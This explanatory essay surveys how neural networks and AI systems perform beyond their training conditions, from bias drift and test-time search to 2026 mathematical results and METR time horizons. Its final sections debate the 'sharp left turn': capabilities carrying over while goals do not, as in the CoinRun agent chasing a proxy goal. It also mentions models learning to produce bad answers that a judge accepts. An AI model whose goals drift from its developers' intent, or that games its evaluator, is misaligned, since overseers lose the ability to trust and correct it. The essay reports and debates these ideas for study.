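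Kang and colleagues trace the drift to two causes. First, a network's weights respond mainly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with these patterns, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. Second, each layer adds constants, called *biases*, that do not depend on the input. When the signal is weak, the biases largely determine the output, and in the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best blind guess. Their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified ReLU network with two classes, but their measurements come from ordinary image classifiers.

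This kind of failure does limited harm. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. A blind guess among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 per example, while a confident mistake that gives the right class a probability of only 1% has a loss of 4.6. But a well-trained network does better than a blind guess in training, so here the theory does predict that drifting towards the guess will normally make its performance worse.

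An exception occurs when the frequencies of the correct answers change. If 90% of patients in the training data are healthy and 99% are healthy at a new hospital, a network that labels everyone healthy will be nine percentage points more accurate there, though it is no better at detecting illness.

Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make networks cautious. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained networks to predict the reward of each choice. With ten equally common classes, guessing without seeing the input gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so it is better to abstain. Networks trained this way tended to abstain when inputs were unfamiliar. It is less clear whether agents behave similarly. The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere, perhaps because every part of the scene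 was familiar and only the arrangement was new.

### When the simplest rule is the right one

Training often favours simple functions, such as straight lines and constants, among the many that fit the data. If the true rule is simple in the same way, this *simplicity bias* can lead a network to a rule that holds everywhere.

Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear rule correctly at any distance from the data, provided there are enough training examples and they surround the origin in every direction. The proof makes the same assumptions about width and training steps. Countless other functions fit those examples and differ elsewhere, but gradient descent does not arrive at them. Errors were much larger in experiments where one input was the same in every training example, or where several inputs were always negative. Real data often have such gaps, as when an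 image collection shows camels only in deserts.

For more complicated rules, designers can build the difficult part into the network. For example, one way to find the shortest route on a map is to repeatedly add distances and take the smallest total. Taking the smallest total is the nonlinear step. If the network's structure already does this, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear, and it can extend that correctly to larger maps. Xu and colleagues confirmed this approach on shortest paths and two other tasks. The approach requires someone to know or search for the right structure, much as researchers had to find digit codes that let transformers add longer numbers.

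A preference for simplicity is harmful when the simplest rule is a shortcut. Zhao points out that a shortcut may be easier for a network to learn than the stable feature, and that nothing in the training data shows the shortcut is unreliable if it works equally often in all the training conditions. For the CoinRun agent, "go right" was a simple rule that earned full reward in training.

Even a network that learns the true rule does not necessarily score higher after a shift, because a rule that is right everywhere scores 100% both before and after. Its score can rise if the training labels contain errors. Suppose a random 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong. A network that has learned the true rule will agree with 90% of held-out labels from the same source and with 100% of correct labels elsewhere, but its score rises only because the labels are more accurate. Learning the true rule is more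 useful when the test problems are harder than the training problems, because a network that has learned a general procedure may solve problems longer than any in training.

### Gains from mismatched training

Training on the test distribution is not always best when data are limited. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, analyse tests that mix several kinds of question. Suppose 90% of an exam is algebra and 10% is geometry, practice in one does not help with the other, and a learner with n examples of a subject has an error rate of 1/n in it. If 100 training examples match the exam, with 90 in algebra and 10 in geometry, the error on the exam is

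0.9 × 1/90 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 2%

With 75 examples in algebra and 25 in geometry, it is

0.9 × 1/75 + 0.1 × 1/25 = 1.6%

The mismatched training cuts the error by a fifth. The learner had many algebra examples and few geometry examples, so it gains much more from the extra geometry examples than it loses from having fewer algebra ones.

The second learner also does better on the exam, where its error is 1.6%, than it would on a test with its own 75/25 training mixture, where its error would be 2%. It therefore generalises upward by both the own-score and the matched-training comparison, although the exam changes only the proportions of familiar subjects. Real networks usually transfer some learning between subjects, and their errors don't fall at exactly this rate, so the best mixture for them will differ. Even with different numbers, examples of a rare but poorly learned subject can reduce error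 more than further examples of a common one.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, whose experiment with weighted images of eights and nines appears earlier, also gives a formula for when a shift helps. *Kernel regression* makes predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Without noise in the labels,

error under shift = error without shift + vᵀO′v

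The list of numbers v depends on the task, the measure of similarity, the training distribution and the amount of data. The matrix O′ describes the mismatch between the training and test distributions. The last term can be positive or negative. In a case with only two components, it might be

2 × v₁² − v₂²

The shift lowers the error by 2 if v is (1, 2) but raises it by 7 if v is (2, 1). O′ had both helpful and harmful components for the images of eights and nines.

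The formula comes from the *replica method*, a physics technique that is not mathematically rigorous, but the formula's predictions closely matched experiments with a three-layer network with 2,000 units per layer. Kernel regression behaves like an infinitely wide network whose internal features stay fixed during training. Most practical networks learn new features, so they only partly fit the theory. The gain also depends on having limited data. With enough examples, the learner approaches the true function, provided that the kernel can represent it, and the mismatch no longer matters.

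The formula compares a learner's performance under shift with its performance on the training distribution. *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) also covers the matched-training comparison, in which the test distribution stays fixed and the training distribution varies. In González's simulations, the share of distribution pairs for which mismatched training usually did better was 14% when the task was to classify points. When the task was to predict a number, the share was 30% with 100 examples, 21% with 500 and 20% with 3,000.

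The gains can be very small. In one case González worked out in detail, the test points clustered around the middle of the interval. Training on points drawn from the same distribution gave an average squared error of 1.0440 times the noise in the data, while training on evenly spread points gave 1.0429. Since no method could get below 1, training on evenly spread points removed about 2.5% of the avoidable error. It probably helped because it provided more examples near the edges, where the matched training set had few. These learners had one input and at most a few dozen parameters, so the percentages do not indicate how often mismatched training helps a deep network.

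Gains like these may reflect a poor learner more than a useful mismatch, according to *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025). A learner better suited to the matched data might have done as well without the mismatch. But the paper proves that mismatch can still help when the learner is as well adapted to its training distribution as an efficient algorithm can be. For certain rules over yes-or-no inputs, an efficient algorithm can learn the rule from some other distribution but not when the training and test distributions are identical. The proof concerns specially constructed families of rules and leaves open how often practical tasks resemble them.

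### Short chains that teach longer ones

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that reinforcement learning can extend a skill to longer problems than those in training, if the training includes enough short ones. In their task, a transformer receives the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and a starting point on one of them, and must name the last point of that chain. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever intermediate steps the model writes down.

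Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task in a single step for chains of every length. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing down one point after another. It could do this efficiently by always moving forward along the chain, or inefficiently by wandering back and forth until it happens to reach the end. Both methods can earn nearly full reward.

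Let each chain have n points. The first main theorem assumes that a share c of the training problems start within a small fixed distance of the end, and that the rest start far from it. Training then makes the probability of a forward step at least 1 − ε at every point, after a time of at most the order of

n² / (c × ε²)

The result holds for any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. Halving the share of easy problems doubles the time limit, and reducing the chance of a wrong step from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the limit by 100.

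The second theorem covers training without easy problems. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until the training time becomes exponential in n, which is never reached in practice with a long chain. The model almost never gets useful information from its reward because the gradients are vanishingly small. The reward is not always zero, since an untrained model that wanders between the chains still reaches the right end about half the time.

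The proof also shows a form of simplicity bias, since training leads to the efficient method rather than the wandering one, even though both would earn the reward. But the model does no better on longer problems than on short ones. Its performance on the longer problems only approaches perfect, because more steps bring more chances of a mistake. The extension to longer problems is also narrow, because every input in training and testing contains two chains of n points, and only the number of steps to the end changes. In the table workflows that Nie and colleagues studied, longer tasks also put more tables on the screen, which caused much of the failure.

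The transformer in the proof has one layer and lacks the usual nonlinear operations. Training adjusts only the part that determines which links the model attends to, and it uses exact average gradients instead of estimates from sampled answers. The model starts with a slight preference for moving forward. No commercial language model fits this description, though this preference resembles the partial ability that pretrained models often have. In further experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed most of the technical assumptions and saw the same behaviour.

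They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. They graded each problem by how much reasoning it required and tested the model on problems of level 15.

| Levels in training | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on levels 1 to 10 scored almost 39 points higher on the level 15 test than the model trained only on level 15, even though its training included no problems as hard as the test. This is a gain by both the difficulty comparison and the matched-training comparison. Longer training would probably not have closed the gap, since the model trained only on level 15 had stopped improving. In a separate experiment, including easy problems still helped when the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems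 were held constant, so greater variety can't explain the whole effect.

However, models trained only on very simple examples also failed at the hardest level, and the theory does not yet show how hard the training problems need to be.

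## Test-time compute and the record of frontier systems

A network's score depends both on what it learned and on how much computation it can use on each problem. *Test-time compute* is computation spent on a problem after training, for example on searching through possible moves, writing longer reasoning or making many attempts. It can raise a score greatly without changing the network's parameters. The system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 used a great deal of test-time compute. A system can therefore go far beyond its training problems even if the network inside it does not generalise upward.

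### Search in Go and Hex

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in 2017, shows how much search can add. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. One could simply play the most probable move. The full program instead looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe in three steps:

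1. The program follows a line of play through the moves it has already examined, choosing at each point the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for positions reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the way.
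3. After many such rounds, the program favours the moves it tried most often.

The bonus stops the search from trying only the moves that looked best at first. After seven tries, a move with a probability of 40% has a bonus proportional to 0.05, compared with 0.10 for an untried move with a probability of 10%.

In a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had beaten the European champion. With search, the same network reached 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point gap means the higher-rated player has a 75% chance of winning. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win fewer than one in 100,000 games.

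None of this gain comes from a distribution shift, because AlphaGo Zero played the same game throughout and also searched during training, with 1,600 rounds per move. The two ratings show what search adds to a network on a familiar task. The search also needs the exact rules of Go to determine the position after each move.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far search can replace training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained every agent with a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's and searches of 64 positions per move, then tested agents on a 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Larger searches improved play substantially before the gains levelled off.

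An agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well. If a lightly trained agent has to search 450 positions per move to reach a certain strength, an agent with ten times the training compute would need to search about 30, and one with a hundred times would need about 2. Jones had expected test-time compute to be much less effective than training compute. He suggests that search can match the effect of more training because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across all of them.

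Jones also used results from small boards to accurately predict how much training compute larger boards would need. But each board size had its own agents, so only Jones's fitted curve had to extrapolate from small boards to large ones.

### Self-play as repeated retraining

AlphaGo Zero's training turns the gains from search into gains for the network. The program plays against itself, using search to choose its moves, and then adjusts the network to lower this loss:

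loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the share of the search's tries spent on each move, and p is the network's probability for that move before the search. The full formula adds a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the network to predict winners, and the second trains it to choose the moves the search found without having to search. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

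Each round also changes the training distribution. After three hours, the games looked like those of human beginners who try to capture as many stones as possible. After 70 hours, they contained several battles at once and a complicated fight over repeated captures. The final network played far above the level of the early games, but it had trained on recent games almost as good as its own. The transformers that labelled slightly longer sums for themselves progressed in a similar way from 10-digit to 100-digit addition.

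AlphaGo Zero does extremely well on the teacher comparison. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A system can thus surpass all human players without its network doing better outside its training distribution than inside it. The system needs a way to produce games slightly better than the network would play alone, and in Go the search provides one.

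### Reasoning for longer than in training

A language model can spend more test-time compute by writing more reasoning before it answers. Developers usually cap the length of this reasoning during reinforcement learning, for instance at 16,000 tokens, and users can allow more. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, say that a model *extrapolates* if

test score with the longer budget > test score with the training budget

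This is an unusual own-score comparison. The problems are the same on both sides, and the unfamiliar condition is the length of the reasoning.

Most models improve little when given more tokens than they were trained to use. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on AIME 2025 with budgets of up to 32,000 tokens, roughly one and a half to two times their training budgets. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought almost no improvement.

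Setlur and colleagues argue that extra reasoning helps when a model is better at checking answers than at finding them. In their simplified account, a model makes independent guesses within one long answer and always identifies a correct one, so its success rate grows with the number of guesses just as pass@k grows with the number of attempts. A model whose guesses are each right 10% of the time would solve 65% of problems with ten guesses and 96% with thirty. If it can't identify correct guesses, thirty guesses help little, because it has no way to choose which one to submit.

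They tested this with a three-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In the number puzzle Countdown, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. After training with budgets of about 500 to 1,000 tokens, the model kept improving at budgets 8 to 16 times as long. In the multiplication of long numbers, where the model was poor at checking its work, a budget 16 times as long raised accuracy by at most 2%. The team then gave the model worked multiplications that included checks and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time it improved with longer budgets, so the task alone did not explain the difference.

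Wrong answers also matter in training, because reinforcement learning makes short failed answers less likely and shifts some of the lost probability to longer answers in which the model checks its work again. When Setlur and colleagues removed the training signal from wrong answers, the model's answers became less varied, and it was more likely to repeat itself when given a larger token budget. Their full method also pairs harder problems with longer budgets. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained this way at up to 16,000 tokens, continued to improve with test budgets of up to 32,000.

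Wu and colleagues report that such methods usually stop helping at three or four times the training budget. One reason is that training only rewards answers that finish within the budget, which teaches the model to stop early. Another is that a model that continues has to build on text longer than any in its training, and it often becomes repetitive.

Their own method avoids the long text by having the model reason for a limited number of tokens, write a summary of one or two paragraphs, discard the reasoning and start again from the problem and the summary. A four-billion-parameter model was trained this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy rose from 40% at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% at about 500,000, more than 30 times the training budget. On another set of competition problems, it rose from 41% to 58% at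 256,000 tokens. The model was trained only on mathematics, but with a long budget it also beat its base model on science questions.

This is a large gain for the system beyond its training conditions. The method works because it keeps the network close to its training distribution. In every round, the model reads a problem and a short summary and then reasons for a familiar length of time, so the main change is the number of rounds.

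Forcing a model to think for longer gives mixed results. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes s1-32B, which scored higher on reasoning tests when researchers stopped it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait". In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), the same method lowered 55 of 64 translation quality scores across eight models. This may be because a translation has no final answer that a model can check.

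In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that even on reasoning tasks, returns shrink as compute budgets grow, and that longer reasoning is associated with models abandoning correct answers. *LEAPS* (2026) tested models on long texts in which they had to track changes, such as which cups someone had swapped. Increasing reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but the paper concludes that more thinking is not enough to solve its tasks.

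### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems whose answers could not have been in their training data, because nobody knew them.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's derivatives pass a certain test, another polynomial map can undo it.

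The third result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow governed by these equations can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification.

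By the difficulty comparison, these are clear successes, since generations of mathematicians had failed to solve the same problems. They also pass the teacher comparison, at least for these questions. The own-score comparison requires a success rate, which depends on how many open problems the systems tried. A laboratory that solves five of the 500 open problems it attempts has five new theorems, even though its 1% success rate is probably far below its model's score on training problems.

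It is harder to say how much of this success comes from generalisation in the network's weights. Search clearly contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. If each agent independently had a one in 5,000 chance of finding the proof, the pass@k formula gives an 86% chance that at least one would succeed. The agents were probably not independent, but the example shows how a large search can make success likely even when each agent is very unlikely to succeed.

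However, making more attempts helps only if the network has some realistic chance of success on each one. A program that wrote mathematical symbols at random would almost certainly not produce a proof in 10,000 attempts, or even in 10,000 billion. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted, for example, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. If he is right, the answer did not come from checking huge numbers of candidates, and the obvious explanation is that the network drew on what it had learned about mathematics. Whether it used that knowledge in a new way or combined known techniques is a separate question.

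Proof checking can show that a finished result is correct. It can also reject faulty steps during the search, so that later attempts build only on sound ones. The 17 hours of verification after the Navier–Stokes search were checking of the first kind, and we cannot tell from them how much checking the agents did during the search.

Further training may also have contributed. Training a model on its own partial results, or on problems closely related to the target, moves the training distribution towards the answer, as in self-play. Ideas from people can have a similar effect. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes result as controversial. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished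 work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a promising method, they had much less to discover.

The proof and its Lean version establish that the result is correct, and the totals for agents and hours show that the search was large. They don't show how much each part of the system contributed. Silver and colleagues could measure the contribution of search in Go because they rated the same network with and without it. A similar test in mathematics would give one fixed model a set of open problems under several conditions: a single attempt, many attempts without a checker, and many attempts with one. Running an older model with the same search would show how much the newer weights matter. The researchers would also have to publish the failures and state whether any training took place during the attempts.

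### Progress from one model to the next

The steady rise in frontier models' capabilities is also easy to mistake for upward generalisation. The best-known measure of this rise comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it is predicted to complete with 50% probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. To calculate it, METR times experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, records how often the model succeeds at each, and fits a curve relating success rate to task length.

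A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon need not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

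*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The growth rate seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

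Each point on METR's chart is a different model with different training. Suppose one model trains on tasks of up to two hours and has a horizon of one hour. Its successor trains on tasks of up to 20 hours and has a horizon of ten. The horizon has grown tenfold, but neither model can reliably do tasks as long as the longest it trained on. Measuring upward generalisation would require comparing each model's horizon with the length of its own training tasks, which developers seldom disclose.

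The pattern of progress suggests that training matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at such tasks too. A year earlier, every model's test designs were clearly below METR's standard, while those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal (2026),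 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

Results from inside the companies suggest the same thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the tasks their own staff give to models. Naam calculated that, at a success rate of 80%, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal gives Naam's figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

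This comes closer to a test of generalisation because it compares one model's results on tidy, checkable tasks with its results on ordinary work. But measurement may explain part of the gap. METR times skilled contractors who are new to a project. An employee who knows the project might finish the same task much faster, so the company would count it as a shorter task. The METR figures in this comparison are also extrapolations from another index of ability, and the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

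### Learning an unfamiliar game

Games that a model has not practised offer a more direct test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all its games and frontier models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026).

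The rise from under 1% to 79% again compares different models. Developers knew about the benchmark for most of that time and could have trained on similar games, though the scores don't show whether they did. The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are more informative because they come from one model, and the set-up around it added about 30 points. Models aren't told the rules of each game, so scores this high mean that current models can work out a lot about a small unfamiliar game while they play it.

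Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether models improve at a long and complicated game. It used Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness. People take two to four hours to play through the part used in the test. Each model played 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook and a database of cards, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of its games counted towards the score, so it had good reason to experiment in the earlier ones.

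GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below an experienced player's score of 20 out of 21. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but they did so from the first game, and Epoch AI saw no sign that models had become better at learning from practice.

The models were held back because they played carelessly and experimented too little with different decks. Creatures and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and so gets about 15 rounds in a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play takes 3.5 and lasts about five. A player builds a new deck before each playthrough, and the best possible deck might score twice as much as the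 worst. Yet each model used one type of deck in at least half of its practice games.

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, which added only 2 to 3.5 points to their scores. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more, so the models could use good advice better than the first result suggested, even though they did not come up with it themselves.

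The expert score comes from one person, and the models' scores are noisy. The models Epoch AI tested are older than those that did well on ARC-AGI-3 in November, so the result may no longer hold for the best systems. The result still shows that models able to do long software tasks could fail to learn from 30 attempts at an unfamiliar game. DeepMind's AdA improved from one try to the next, but its training had rewarded such improvement, and its tasks were much shorter.

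Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that agents with tools and ways to verify their work can do things a model cannot do alone. For example, an agent that has to use an unfamiliar programming library can read the documentation, try a command, and use the error message to correct it. Although the library is new to the network, the agent succeeds by breaking the problem into familiar steps, much as the reasoning cache does with long reasoning.

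The mathematical results and the difference that the set-up made on ARC-AGI-3 both support this argument as a claim about whole systems. The Earthborne Rangers results suggest a limit. Epoch AI briefly tried adding code execution, and also ran the models in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, without significant improvement. The reason may be the kind of feedback available. A proof checker can identify the wrong line, whereas a poor score after a playthrough of several hours doesn't show which of a hundred decisions caused it.

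## Arguments about AI outrunning its training

Future AI systems may be able to do things far beyond anything in their training. Researchers who take this prospect seriously disagree about what would follow. They distinguish a system's *capabilities* (what it can do) from its *alignment* (how well its aims match what its developers intended). Either could carry over to unfamiliar conditions without the other.

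### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities will generalise much further than alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system begins to work very well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its alignment fails to carry over.

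His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. It never selected for rocket engineering, yet people reached the Moon, so their abilities worked far outside the conditions in which they had evolved. But leaving more descendants did not become their aim. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment these drives led to children. Later humans could reason about how to spread their genes, but they did not adopt that as a goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

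Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes an explanation of this asymmetry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague. The world corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it does not correct goals in the same way. An engineer who overestimates the strength of steel will see a bridge collapse, while one who cares about applause rather than safety will see nothing wrong as long as safe bridges earn applause.

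Falling scores on shifted benchmarks do not refute Soares's prediction, because it does not require a system to do better in new fields than in training. Early rockets often exploded, and hunters were probably more reliable at hunting than engineers were at launching rockets, but the Moon landing is still a success when tasks are compared by difficulty. Similarly, a system that completes 95% of its training tasks and 30% of the tasks in a new science has a large generalisation gap, but it could still transform that science.

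The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, shows on a small scale that an agent can keep its skills while losing the intended goal. It gained no new skill, so it supports only the part of the prediction about goals.

### What made human abilities jump

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human abilities jumped for reasons that do not apply to AI training. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it is lost when they die because their genes pass on almost none of it. Once people could teach one another, each generation could build on what the last had learned.

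Suppose each generation discovers ten useful facts. Without teaching, the hundredth generation knows only its own ten, but if each generation teaches the next everything it knows, the hundredth knows 1,000. The gain comes from keeping earlier discoveries, not from better brains, though from outside it looks like a sudden leap in ability.

AI developers do not waste learning in this way, because they train language models on humanity's accumulated writing and can copy everything a network has learned. As Byrnes summarises the argument, people pass on far more information than other animals do, and language models already resemble people in this respect. Pope concludes that AI will not make a similar leap.

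On his account, the Moon landing is also weak evidence that a single trained network could go far beyond its training without being trained further. An engineer of the 1960s had studied rockets, so her work was fairly close to her own training. Humanity as a whole did go far beyond its starting point, but it did so by repeatedly learning from its latest results, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

Pope prefers to compare AI training with one person's learning. On the podcast AXRP, he said that the brain learns mostly by predicting sensory input and a little from reward, much as developers pretrain a language model and then apply reinforcement learning. He also warned that deep learning is very difficult to reason about by analogy, a caution that applies to his own comparison as well as Soares's.

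### New data or a way to judge

Pope sees two main ways a system could go beyond the data it was given. It could gather new data, for example by running biology experiments faster than people can. Or it could learn from its own output, if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It would then generate many attempts, score them and train on the best.

Scoring matters because it can raise the share of good answers in the training data. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, and its judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts nine good ones and 18 bad ones, so a third of the new training data is good. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture, repeating the process raises the share to 69% and then 91%. If the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, the share stays at 10% however long the process runs.

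The calculation assumes that the judge stays equally reliable. In practice, a model may learn to produce exactly the bad answers that the judge accepts. The general point still fits the experiments well. Search and the rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero a judge, and transformers trained on their own answers learned to add longer numbers only when a filter removed suspect answers.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objects that a system can get better at learning. A system that learned ten times as much from each experiment would need only a tenth of the experiments, so the supply of data would not set a fixed limit. Byrnes similarly argues that some scientists make much more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that many useful results go unnoticed in papers that nobody has analysed well. He therefore rejects counting an AI's new datasets and training runs as a way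 to tell how far it has gone beyond human knowledge.

These objections weaken Pope's case that progress must be gradual, but an AI would still need some way to tell good ideas from bad. The language models' failure to improve at Earthborne Rangers also suggests that better learning does not come automatically with other abilities.

### Predicting text and writing it

Language models start by learning from human writing, but Yudkowsky argues that this need not limit them to human ability, because predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it.

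Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose an author picks two prime numbers, 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author only has to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. A computer can quickly multiply two primes hundreds of digits long, but factoring the product is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on that difficulty. Similarly, a scientist can write down a surprising result after seeing it in the laboratory, but a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment.

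Training on human text therefore does not limit a network to human ability. But a network may never acquire an ability that its training task requires. A network that cannot factor large numbers keeps a high loss on the few digits that depend on factoring, and gradient descent can lower the total loss more easily in other ways.

A model that did learn to factor numbers would outperform the people it learned from on a task from its training distribution, which is different from doing well in unfamiliar conditions. It also might not display the ability. A perfect imitator of weak chess players, sampled at a temperature of 1, plays weak chess even if predicting those players required a deep understanding of the game. Developers would need further training or a suitable prompt to bring out the stronger ability.

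### Why alignment might carry further

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, reverses Soares's prediction in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). In Byrnes's summary, Millidge and Pope argue that people usually find it easier to know what they want than to bring it about. Most people don't know how to engineer a plague, for example, but they know they are against it. If an AI learns such preferences, they can guide its choices about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

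Language models also have a lot of material to learn human preferences from. A reader commenting on Byrnes's review lists personal anecdotes, court judgments and books of philosophy, and contrasts these with the few crude drives that evolution gave people.

However, a model can know what people want without being motivated to provide it. People also have clear preferences mainly about outcomes they understand. Someone who is against plagues may be unable to tell whether a DNA sequence would cause one, so their approval or rejection of it would be no better than a guess. Millidge's argument is strongest where the system can and does honestly explain the consequences of its plans, but making the system honest is part of the alignment problem.

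### How autonomously a system learns

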